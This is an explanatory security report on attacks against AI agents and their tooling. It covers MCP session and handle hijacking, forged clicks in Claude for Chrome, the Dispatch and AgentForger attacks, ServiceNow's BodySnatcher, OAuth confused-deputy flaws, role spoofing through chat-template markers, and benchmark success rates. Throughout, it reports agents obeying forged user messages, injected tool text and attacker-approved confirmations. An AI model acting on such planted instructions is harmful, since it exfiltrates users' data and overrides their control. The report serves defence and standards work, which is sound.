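In "session hijack prompt injection", the attacker gets the server to deliver a message to the victim. A large service may run several copies of its server that share a queue of outgoing messages. Suppose the victim's client is connected to copy A. The attacker sends a request to copy B with the victim's session identifier, and B puts the resulting message in the queue under that identifier. Copy A then finds the message in the queue and sends it to the victim's client. The attack works because the server is designed to accept the identifier as sufficient proof that the sender owns the session.

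The guidance mentions two variations. In the first, the server lets a client reconnect and collect an answer it missed. An attacker can start a request under the victim's identifier and disconnect before the answer arrives, so the victim's client collects it. In the second, the server can change which tools it offers during a session, and the attacker may be able to enable a tool the user doesn't know about.

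"Session hijack impersonation" is simpler and needs no queue. When the victim signs in, the server issues a session identifier, then accepts it without checking who is presenting it. With that identifier, an attacker can call the server's tools directly and get the answers. If the shop's order server worked like this, an attacker could read a customer's order history without sending the model anything.

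The two attacks leave evidence in different places. A planted message reaches the victim's agent, so it may appear in the conversation transcript. Impersonation bypasses the agent, so the shop would have to look in the server's logs for signs such as calls under one session identifier from two distant places.

The guidance sets the same requirements against both attacks. Servers that use authorisation must verify every incoming request, and no server may use sessions for authentication. It also recommends storing session data under a combination of user ID and session ID, with the user ID taken from the access token. An attacker who signs in with their own account and presents a stolen session ID will then find no data under that combination.

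### From sessions to handles

The specification of 28 July 2026 removed protocol sessions, so servers that follow it no longer issue the identifiers these attacks rely on. It also removed the features behind both variations. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client whose connection breaks can no longer collect the missed answer and has to resend its request under a new number. Lists of tools no longer vary between connections, so an attacker can't alter the list for a single victim's session.

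The new rules also make unexpected prompts easier to recognise. According to the Model Context Protocol release-candidate post, a server may ask the user for something only while it is processing a request from that user's client. A confirmation box that appears when the agent is idle is therefore a sign that something is wrong.

According to the Model Context Protocol release announcement, developers had asked for sessions to be dropped to make their servers more reliable and easier to scale, since any copy of a server can now handle any request. Security was not the main reason for the change.

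Older servers will remain in use for some time. The SSE transport was already deprecated when JFrog examined oatpp-mcp, but the maintainers have given it another year before they may remove it. Anthropic was still rolling out support for the new version across its products on the day of the release (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). Operators should record which version each server uses, because the November guidance still applies to the older ones.

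Attackers can also steal the handles that have replaced session identifiers. The current Model Context Protocol guidance calls this "state handle hijacking". Suppose the courier's server gives the shop's agent a handle for a customer's delivery booking. An attacker obtains the handle and uses it to request a new delivery address through the courier's tool. If the server doesn't check whether the booking belongs to the caller, the courier delivers the kettle to the attacker.

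Anyone who has a handle can gain access, but only on servers that skip the ownership check. Backslash Security, which sells security software, gives the warning without that condition. Still, handles probably leak more easily than session identifiers did, because they can end up wherever the conversation does, including saved transcripts, memory notes and screenshots customers send to support.

This is why a server should bind each handle to a verified user. Binding still works after an attacker has seen the handle, when its randomness no longer helps. Suppose the courier's server stores a booking under the pair (customer 17, handle K). If an attacker signs in as customer 52 and presents K, the server looks up (customer 52, K) and finds no booking. The server has to take the customer number from the verified access token, because an attacker could enter 17 if the server accepted a number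 supplied in the request.

Binding also protects against the reverse attack, in which an attacker plants their own handle in a victim's conversation so that the victim's agent adds an address or a payment to the attacker's booking. The server rejects the agent's request because the handle belongs to another user.

Binding has two gaps. If the agent uses one access token for all customers, the courier's server binds every handle to the same user, so the shop's own application has to check which customer each handle belongs to. If a server lets people fill a basket without signing in, it has no user to bind the handle to. It can only make handles long, random and short-lived, and require a sign-in for valuable actions.

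The new protocol also passes other stored information through the client. When a server needs confirmation in the middle of a task, it can send the client a block of data recording the task's progress, which the client returns with the user's answer. The release-candidate post gives the example of a request to delete three files. If the server relies on the returned data to know which files the user agreed to delete, a dishonest client could change the list. A server can prevent this by signing the data together with the user's identity.

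### A forged click in the browser

A browser or desktop program turns the user's clicks and typing into requests. An attacker who can imitate the user there doesn't need to steal a session identifier, because the victim's own browser supplies it.

Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's browser extension, which lets Claude read web pages and act on them, including on sites where the user is signed in. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, because it checked which website a message came from but not which program had sent it. Other browser extensions can run scripts there, so a rogue extension could give Claude any instruction. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and described it as a confused-deputy problem. According to CyberScoop, LayerX notified Anthropic on 27 April and considered the 6 May fix only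 partial.

After ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped scripts on the page from supplying their own text and limited them to choosing from nine tasks with fixed prompts. Three of these tasks work with the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The Hacker News (2026) describes how Manifold Security found a way to start the tasks without a click from the user. Anthropic's extension started a task when a certain button on claude.ai was clicked, but it didn't check isTrusted, the browser property that shows whether a click came from a person or a script. A rogue extension could create the button, select a task and forge the click.

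Anthropic had restricted what scripts could request but had not restricted which scripts could make requests. Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, which seems wrong because the attacker writes no text and Claude reads a prompt that Anthropic wrote. Manifold reproduced the attack with the extension set to three Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Fable), as expected when the fault is outside the model.

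The flaw's severity depends on whether the user has switched on "Act without asking". By default, the extension asks the user to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold scores the flaw at 7.7. With the setting on, the task runs immediately, and the score rises to 9.6. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose*, this setting effectively hands personal data to infected extensions. That may overstate what Manifold demonstrated, because the mechanism The Hacker News describes lets an attacker start a task, but getting the results back would take a further step.

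Manifold also reported that the extension's side panel could start in a mode that skips all permission checks if its address contained a certain setting. Only the extension can currently build such an address, so an attacker could not exploit this without another flaw. Combined with the forged click, such a flaw would remove the approval step even for users who had kept the default.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day before closing both reports. Anthropic said it was already tracking the underlying cause of the forged click under the ClaudeBleed report, which remained "open pending a complete fix". It treated the side-panel report as informative only, because the extension uses that setting just for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. But according to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved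 before 9 June. The outlet also unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and confirmed that both problems were still present.

Version 1.0.81 followed on 16 July, but Punto Informatico did not know whether it fixed the forged click. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the extension left beta in late August under the name Claude in Chrome and is now available on all paid plans. A company whose staff use it should test the current version for the flaw, since these reports don't show whether Anthropic has fixed it.

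Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects forged clicks. This would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated, but a script that can change the page might still trick a person into clicking a disguised button. In the meantime, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advises users to turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they don't fully trust, and limit which accounts the assistant can use.

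### When the approval button is on the same page

An approval step protects the user only if an attacker can't give the approval. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes an attack on Claude Dispatch, which lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop is an agent that can run commands on their computer. A browser extension that controlled claude.ai could send instructions through Dispatch as though the user had typed them. The commands could run on a different computer from the one with the extension, as long as it was signed in to the same Claude account.

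In the demonstration, the researchers sent four prompts and automated the clicks on the "Allow" buttons. Claude did not install an unfamiliar package at first, so the researchers sent a reassuring message written as if it came from the user. Claude then installed the package, which opened the Calculator program as harmless proof that the researchers' code had run.

The model did better here than the software around it because it at least hesitated. But once an attacker controls the user's channel to the model, any question meant for the user goes to the attacker. A confirmation request would have to reach the user by a route the web page can't access, such as a prompt from the desktop program.

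Anthropic received the report on 14 May 2026, accepted it, and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman, whose company sells protection against such attacks, argues that retiring Dispatch leaves the underlying design in place, because other Claude features also let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine.

### A link that builds an agent

OpenAI's Workspace Agents can use a company's email, chat and file storage and can run on a schedule. Users create them by describing what they want to a builder in ChatGPT. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes how an attacker could operate this builder through a link. The link could contain a first instruction, which the page submitted as soon as it loaded.

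This is a form of cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link or another website makes a victim's signed-in browser do something the victim didn't intend. The attacker usually forges a single action, such as a password change, but here forged an instruction to build a whole agent.

The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* points out that the existing connection meant no new consent screen appeared to warn the victim. The victim then only had to click a genuine chatgpt.com link, which Zenity disguised as a productivity tip in its test email.

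In Zenity's test, the builder then created an agent, attached the services that the victim had already connected, and turned off the approval step for Outlook. It published the agent with several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes. It also started a preview, which ran the agent on the victim's real accounts. On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results.

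The instruction reached the model the way a user's request normally does, in a session that belonged to the user. It also fit the builder's purpose, since it asked for an agent that handles email. Training the model to be more cautious might have led it to flag the missing approvals, but only the web page could have detected that the victim never wrote the request.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Zenity does not describe the fix.

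It attributes the flaw partly to the page, which submitted the instruction automatically, and partly to the builder, which let the same instruction switch off the new agent's approvals. If OpenAI changed only the page, an attacker who reached the builder another way could still switch off approvals. Requiring a person to change approvals through a separate control would prevent this.

Once the agent was live, it ran on a schedule without the victim opening ChatGPT again, so closing the browser tab would not have stopped it. To respond to the attack, a company would have had to find the agent, delete it and its schedules, and check what it had already sent.

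## How can an attacker act under someone else's account?

An attacker does not need to steal a session if the application lets anyone claim to be someone else. Two separate checks should prevent this. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what that person may do.

Authentication and authorization can fail independently. A thief who signs in with a customer's password has defeated authentication, and the application then correctly gives the thief everything the customer is entitled to. If an honest customer signs in and can read a neighbour's order history, authorization has failed.

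### Requests from Slack, email and other agents

Suppose the shop's clerks can question the agent from Slack, a workplace messaging service. A clerk has signed in to Slack but not to the order system. When she asks for the week's refunds, a program called an integration forwards her message with her Slack identity. The shop's application can authenticate the integration, usually with a shared secret, but it depends on the integration to identify the clerk. It also has to match her Slack account to a staff account, and if the match is wrong, it treats her as a different employee.

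Email gives the application even less evidence of who is writing. The sender's software fills in the "From" line, and although mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain it claims, they can't confirm who wrote it. When another company's agent contacts the shop, there is one more intermediary between the shop and the person making the request.

When the agent queries the order database with its own broad credentials instead of the clerk's, the database can't apply the clerk's permissions because it never receives her name. If she may see only her own department's refunds, the shop's application has to enforce that limit.

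### BodySnatcher: an administrator's account for the price of an email address

ServiceNow's software handles internal requests at large organisations, such as support tickets and equipment orders. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, originally ran only workflows that developers had laid out in advance. Another application, Now Assist AI Agents, adds agents that can plan a task and use tools. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider with no account could use the two products together to act as any user. He named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

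Integrations such as Slack bots reach the chatbot through a common interface, the Virtual Agent API. For each kind of integration, ServiceNow keeps a record called a provider, which determines how the integration authenticates itself and how ServiceNow matches each user to a ServiceNow account. Auto-linking does this matching automatically, so employees don't have to sign in a second time.

ServiceNow added new providers so that outside AI agents could use this interface, but it shipped them to every customer with the same unchanging secret. It also let auto-linking accept an email address alone as proof of identity. Anyone who had the secret could therefore supply an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow would treat the rest of the conversation as the administrator's. Multi-factor authentication and single sign-on didn't prevent this because they protect the login page, which the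 attacker didn't need to use.

Even so, Costello rates the risk from these two mistakes as fairly small. An attacker with only the secret was still an unknown outsider. An attacker who also used the linking flaw could at most message human support staff in the administrator's name, perhaps to ask for a new account. The replies went to an address the attacker didn't control, so a support worker who asked a question would have got no sensible answer.

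The attack could do damage because requests to the chatbot could reach the AI agents. ServiceNow intended outside agents to connect through a separate interface that requires a login. Costello found that this interface only reformatted each request and put it in Virtual Agent's queue. An attacker could write a request in that format and send it through the Virtual Agent API, which did not require that login. The request could then start an internal workflow that runs AI agents.

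Any active agent would run if the user calling it had the necessary permissions, even if no one had deployed it to a chat channel. Administrators generally believed that undeployed agents were out of reach. The attacker was calling as an administrator, and ServiceNow supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and role assignments.

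| What the attacker could use | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| The shared secret | Contact with the chatbot as an unknown outsider |
| The secret and linking by email address | Messages in an administrator's name, with no view of the replies |
| Both, and the route to AI agents | Use of any active agent with the administrator's permissions |
| All of these, and the example agent | A new account with full administrator rights |

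In Costello's demonstration, the example agent created a user and gave it the administrator role. Costello then set a password for the new user through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in. His instructions to the agent described the task plainly, with no manipulative wording, so training the model to resist jailbreaks would not have helped.

ServiceNow had put the record-creation tool in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each of the two changes. Costello couldn't see the questions, but he could predict when they would come. He waited a few seconds, then sent his approval through the same channel and under the same false identity as the original request.

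### Dates, versions and severity

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. According to The Hacker News, that update covered most of the installations that ServiceNow hosts. Organisations that run the software themselves had to install it on their own. AppOmni lists these versions as affected:

| Product | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
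| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.1 and earlier, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026), lists 5.0.26 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents. The discrepancy doesn't change the advice to upgrade. ServiceNow published the record on 12 January 2026 and rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 9.8, but on an older version of the CVSS scale, so the two scores don't indicate a disagreement.

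In a statement quoted by Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks on its customers that used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation in the entry it added to the vulnerability record on 14 January. Such an attack would be easy to miss, because the agent's actions would appear under a real administrator's name. An organisation that ran an affected version could look for agent runs that the named user doesn't remember starting.

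ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the example agent. Costello calls these "point-in-time fixes", since customers may have built their own agents and integrations with the same weaknesses. AppOmni, which sells monitoring for ServiceNow, recommends requiring a second factor whenever an outside identity is linked to an account. This requires both changing the setting and making sure the linking script carries out the check. AppOmni also advises reviewing agents before they go live and switching off unused ones. ServiceNow's console flags agents idle for more than 90 days.

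Faulty account linking is older than these agents. Slides by Kaixuan Luo for the Black Hat security conference (2025) recap earlier attacks that linked accounts to the wrong person. These attacks covered 24 major platforms, including smart-home systems, voice assistants and language-model services with plugins, and some needed only one click from the victim.

### A remembered consent in MCP

In BodySnatcher, the attacker claimed to be the administrator. An attacker can also trick a program that the victim has already authorized, without impersonating the victim. This is called a confused-deputy attack, and a well-documented version in MCP depends on how programs obtain permission through OAuth.

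OAuth is a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The program sends the user to the service's authorization server, where she signs in and approves access on a consent screen. The server then sends a short-lived code to the program's redirect address, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. The server identifies each program by a client ID.

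Many MCP servers are proxies, which stand between AI applications and an existing service such as online file storage. The storage service may know the proxy under one fixed client ID, whichever AI application is behind it. On its other side, the proxy may let any AI application register itself and receive a client ID of its own, a feature called dynamic client registration. The attack, as described in Model Context Protocol's security guidance, then takes these steps:

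1. A clerk connects her usual AI application through the proxy and approves the access. The storage service saves a cookie in her browser as a reminder that she has approved the proxy's client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the clerk a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
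4. She clicks it, and the proxy forwards her to the storage service under its usual client ID. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for an access token and can now reach the clerk's files through the proxy.

The clerk consented at the first step, but only to her own application. The storage service can't detect the switch, because both requests reach it under the same client ID. Only the proxy can distinguish the two clients, so the fix has to be made there.

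The guidance requires the proxy to get a user's consent for each client before forwarding the user to the outside service. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the result. The address matters because an attacker who registers a client can presumably give it any name, including that of a popular AI application.

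To keep an attacker from getting around the consent page, the proxy has to reject any redirect address that differs at all from the registered one. It must also generate a random value for each request, store it only after the user approves, and check that the outside service returns the same value. If the proxy stored the value earlier, an attacker could craft a link that skipped the approval. The proxy must also prevent other websites from embedding the page, since they could disguise its "approve" button as something else.

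These mistakes occur in practice. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports one-click account takeovers in remote MCP servers run by several well-known organisations. It traces the takeovers to a mismatch between the specification, which treats an MCP server as a protected resource, and the proxies that most developers build.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated dynamic client registration but did not remove it, so proxies that still support it remain exposed. The protocol now recommends Client ID Metadata Documents instead, in which a client's ID is a web address where it publishes its details. This ties most clients to a domain that someone controls, but it can't by itself stop an attacker from impersonating programs that receive their authorization codes on the user's own computer. An attacker can also buy a domain, so a proxy should still ask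 the user for consent for each new client.

The same release addressed a related attack on clients that use several authorization servers. An attacker who runs one of these servers may trick a client into sending that server a code that an honest server issued. Authorization servers should now identify themselves in their responses, and clients must check this identification, if present, before they redeem a code.

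### Token passthrough

A proxy can also create a security risk with tokens that users granted properly. Suppose the shop's agent sends an access token to the courier's MCP server, which forwards it unchanged to the courier's booking system. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it.

One danger is that the MCP server doesn't check which service a token was issued for. A token normally includes an audience, the service that is supposed to accept it. If the courier's server ignores the audience, an attacker who steals a token for a less important service, such as a shared calendar, may be able to use it to change deliveries.

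When the MCP server forwards a valid token, the booking system may rely on the server to have checked it already. The booking system's logs may also list the wrong program as the source of the request, which would mislead anyone investigating a theft. And if clients can use the same token directly with the booking system, they can bypass any limits that the MCP server places on them.

The Model Context Protocol's draft specification requires a client to state which server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject any token issued for a different recipient. If the server needs to call another system, it must get a separate token from that system's authorization server. The courier would then have one token for requests from the shop to its MCP server and another for requests from that server to the booking system. Someone who steals either token can still use it where it is valid,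 so both should expire quickly.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) suggest further limiting what a token permits inside a service. Their *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A payment service may consist of a dozen small programs, and an access token passed among them can end up in a log. The draft recommends that the service exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is tied to one operation and its details. A thief who finds the transaction token for a 40-dollar refund can't use it to issue a 400-dollar refund.

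### What an agent can prove about itself

Suppose a customer asks her own shopping assistant to return a cracked kettle. The assistant tells the shop's agent that it comes from a well-known company and acts for customer 17. Anyone could write that, so the shop needs evidence from outside the text of the message.

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent like any other workload, or running piece of software, and identify it with methods companies already use for their servers. Each agent gets a unique identifier and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with a private key, which is never sent with the message, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signature also covers the contents of the request, someone who intercepts the request can't reuse its signature on a different one.

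The draft advises against static API keys, the long-lived secret strings that many programs use to identify themselves. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, and operators tend to leave keys in place because replacing them takes effort. ServiceNow's shared secret had these faults and was also the same for every customer. The draft instead recommends credentials that expire soon and renew automatically. Before issuing one, the identity system can check which software is running and on what machine.

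The draft also says that the language model must have no access to these credentials. The software around the model should add them to a request after the model has chosen a tool. An attacker who manipulates the model then can't get it to reveal a key, because the key was never in its context window.

A valid signature shows which program sent a request but not what led the program to send it. If the shopping assistant has just read a malicious web page, it may sign a request that the page's author wanted. Before BodySnatcher, AppOmni's researchers tricked AI agents inside ServiceNow into recruiting more powerful agents for a malicious task. Checking each agent's identity would not have exposed the attack, because all the agents were genuine.

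### What it can prove about its user

When an agent makes requests on a user's behalf, Kasselman and colleagues recommend an OAuth access token that identifies the agent and the user in separate fields. The service that receives the token must take both into account. For example, a shop can then limit a customer's assistant to that customer's orders. It can also block an assistant that has caused trouble without closing the customer's account, and its logs will record that the assistant made the request. The shop could do none of this if the customer had given the assistant her password.

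The customer grants the token by signing in to the shop's authorization server in her browser and approving the access. The assistant receives a code and exchanges it for the token, using its own credential to authenticate. A thief who intercepts the code would still need the assistant's private key.

A cautious shop would permit an action only if the customer is entitled to it, the shop allows this assistant to do it, and the customer's approval covers it. If she approved access only to her order history, the assistant can look up the kettle but can't request a refund, although she could request one herself on the website.

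The assistant could ask her in its chat window whether to go ahead with the refund, but according to the draft, her confirmation there does not count as authorization. The assistant has to get a fresh approval from the authorization server, which can send a notification to the customer's phone. If ServiceNow had sent its two confirmation questions to a device registered to the administrator, Costello's blind approvals would have failed. The existing protocol for these notifications is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task, according to the draft, and someone may need to design a better one.

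### Unfinished standards

None of this is an agreed standard yet. Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, published the first version of the draft in March 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted it, and had replaced their text with its own draft by 9 September. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the proposal, so the text can still change a great deal.

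The draft mostly combines existing standards and excludes what may be the hardest part, translating the task a user gives an agent into permissions. It calls this task a "mission", which users usually express in ordinary language. A customer who says "sort out my broken kettle" presumably wants the shop to find her order and refund it. She may or may not want a replacement, and she surely doesn't want a refund on the toaster she bought last week. A general permission to request refunds would cover the toaster too. The shop could limit the permission to one order, but the language model will often have to pick which one.

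The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised the same difficulty in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. It also asked how to handle information that becomes sensitive when an agent combines it. The shop might let a clerk see delivery addresses and, separately, requests from customers to hold their parcels while they are on holiday. An agent that joined the two could list the empty houses.

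The NIST paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents, and it ends with requests for comment. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned.

NIST plans to start with agents that companies run internally, where an employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses. The customer's shopping assistant is an external agent from an untrusted source, a category Booth and colleagues leave for possible later work. Meanwhile, the shop can let an unknown agent ask about the returns policy, but require the customer to sign in on the shop's own page and authorize the agent before it can see or change an order.

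## How can text pass for a message from the user or the system?

The application checks a user's sign-in before the language model reads anything. The model receives only text and role labels, so an attacker who can't get into a manager's account may still be able to write something that the model treats as the manager's words.

### How the labels get into the text

Before each run of the model, the application joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results using formatting rules called a chat template. The template puts a marker at the start and end of each message and writes the role beside the opening marker. A program called a tokenizer then turns the result into tokens, each with a number. The markers usually have reserved numbers. In a well-built system, only the template can produce those numbers, so if someone types out a marker, the tokenizer gives it the numbers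 for ordinary text.

A model could identify every speaker correctly from the reserved markers. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that it only has to find the most recent marker and read the role that follows, which a very small network could do. But training doesn't force a model to learn this rule, because judging by style gives almost the same answers in ordinary conversations, where short requests come from users and structured data comes from tools. The two methods disagree only when a tool result contains text that looks like a user's request, and attackers supply such text.

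A marker also doesn't prove where the text came from. It is just another token, and its effect depends on what the model learned about it in training, whereas a server can verify a cryptographic signature by calculation.

### Markers that the application lets through

Developers of open-weight models publish the text of the markers that separate messages. If the tokenizer handles a customer's email in the same way as the template, a marker typed into the email becomes identical to those the application writes. An attacker can then start a "system" message in the middle of the email.

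In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. All of them converted typed markers into reserved numbers. The usual remedy is a setting that treats markers in messages as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained open to forgery with it on. The setting covers only the tokens that a model's publisher lists as special, and many publishers leave out the markers for tool calls and tool results. Operators who rely on the setting should therefore test it with every marker in the template.

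Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much reserved tokens help an attacker. They put the same forged markers in a tool result, encoded either as reserved tokens or as ordinary text. With ordinary text, the rate at which the agent called the attacker's tool was 39 to 66 percentage points lower on three of four model families. On Qwen3-8B it was only 8 points lower, because the model still treated the forged text as a real message based on its wording.

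Yang and colleagues found a smaller effect when the system prompt only described the task. Forged user messages succeeded 99.9% of the time with the reserved numbers and 92.8% without them. Their test was easier for the attacker, who only needed to make a certain phrase appear in the output. The reserved numbers mattered more when the system prompt also told the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that instruction cut the success rate of plain injections to 4.1%, but forged messages still succeeded 98.3% of the time with the reserved numbers and 50.0% without them.

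One fix is to encode message text with a tokenizer that never converts typed characters into the numbers reserved for markers. Deleting marker text from messages also blocks the forgery, but it damages legitimate content, such as a programmer's question about chat templates. An operator who runs an open-weight model can change the tokenizer, but one who uses a commercial model depends on the provider to do it.

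The software that inserts customer text into a prompt can also let markers through. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines the assumption that HTML escaping, which neutralises code in web pages, also protects prompts. Escaping changes characters that matter to a browser, so a marker made of other characters would pass through unchanged.

A tokenizer that works correctly still lets through text that imitates the markers of a user message. Edelman and colleagues placed fake markers and a fake user request in tool results, then compared how often models carried out a malicious task when the request was forged and when it came from a real user. Forged requests worked about as well as real ones on GPT-5.4 (47.8% and 49.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (29.7% and 28.6%). The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, at 22.0% and 34.8%. The researchers let the attacker insert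 any text, so forged requests may work less often through tools that filter their output, but an inbox accepts almost any text.

When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that merely sounded like another speaker, it did very well on new examples of that attack, but forged markers in Qwen's own format still misled it. Training on forged markers gave no protection against text that sounded like another speaker.

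### Prose that claims authority

An attacker can leave out the markers and write "I am the user", or present a paragraph as a notice from an administrator. Ye and colleagues tested such claims with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model assigns to a piece of text. When they put users' messages under a tool label, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from a user.

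They then introduced the same command, to send out a secret file, in 212 ways. Some introductions simply stated that the user had written it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text.

The same method works with a model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's reasoning. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but changed the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the attack depended more on the style than on the argument.

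Role confusion probably doesn't explain every injection. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found that the internal signal for a text's role influenced whether one model followed injected instructions, but in another model the signal and the behavior were separate. He also distinguishes cases where the user has delegated authority. If a clerk tells the agent to do whatever an attached document says, the agent can obey the document without mistaking who wrote it.

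### MCP Security Bench

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a tool poses as the user. The attacker publishes a malicious MCP server and controls its tools' names, descriptions, parameters and responses, but not the model or the user's messages. The benchmark has 65 user tasks in ten settings, such as travel and academic search. The researchers made 405 malicious tools by altering ordinary ones and combined them with six harmful goals, producing 2,000 test cases across twelve attack types.

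The agents ran real tools, and the researchers checked the workspace afterwards to see whether, for instance, a file had changed. In the user impersonation attack, a tool returns text written as if by the user, stating that the earlier task is finished and giving the agent a more urgent one.

This table shows the attack success rate for four of the attack types and the average over all twelve, in per cent.

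| Model | User impersonation | False error message | Instruction in tool description | Request for unneeded data | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.8 | 64.9 | 2.6 | 95.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.6 | 66.6 | 1.0 | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.6 | 85.3 | 18.4 | 92.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.9 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 46.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.9 | 65.9 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 52.5 |
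| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.0 | 17.1 | 4.9 | 58.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1 | 19.0 | 4.9 | 46.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.1 | 25.9 | 2.1 | 62.5 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5 | 19.0 | 52.5 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 48.9 | 98.8 | 37.2 |
| All ten models | 45.7 | 39.2 | 20.2 | 76.5 | 40.4 |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool that posed as the user, yet it followed nearly half of the instructions hidden in tool descriptions. This may be because the application in this benchmark puts tool descriptions in the system prompt, so a malicious supplier's text carries the system label, which has the highest rank. A model that has learned to trust the system prompt would have more reason to obey that text.

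Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because the attacks need an agent that is good at calling tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this pattern, since it completed the most user tasks and attacks on it succeeded most often. GPT-5 doesn't, since it completed 84% of user tasks under attack, but attacks on it succeeded less often than average. The researchers also multiply the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks resisted, and GPT-5 scored highest at 0.53 ($0.843 \times 0.628$).

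Most of these models now have newer versions. The benchmark also builds its attacks from stock phrases, which a model can learn to reject without learning to identify the speaker. The results are therefore more useful for comparing routes of attack than for estimating the risk to a current agent.

### False history and wrong labels

The application gives the agent the earlier conversation each time it runs, and some applications keep that conversation in the customer's browser and accept whatever the browser returns. A dishonest customer can then edit an old reply so that the agent appears to have already approved a refund. Ye and colleagues mention that faked replies like this can make the model appear to have complied before.

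In this attack, the application puts genuine markers around the false reply. The tokenizer works correctly, and the model has no original to compare the reply with. The shop can prevent the attack by storing the conversation on its own server, accepting only the newest message from the browser, and always giving that message the user role.

An application can also give text the wrong level of authority without any forgery. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) compares how the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assign messages to levels. In Anthropic's Messages interface, tool results are sent inside user messages, in a structured block that keeps them at the tool level. If a developer pastes an email into the same message as ordinary text, the email gets the user's authority.

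### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. OpenAI has since added a "developer" level between system and user, according to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). The model's provider then writes at the system level, and an operator such as the shop writes at the developer level.

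Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a process of elimination. Let $R_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $A_k$ contain those that satisfy the instructions of role $k$, counting down from the highest role. The responses still allowed after role $k$ are then

$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap A_k,$$

unless that set is empty, in which case $R_k$ stays the same as $R_{k-1}$.

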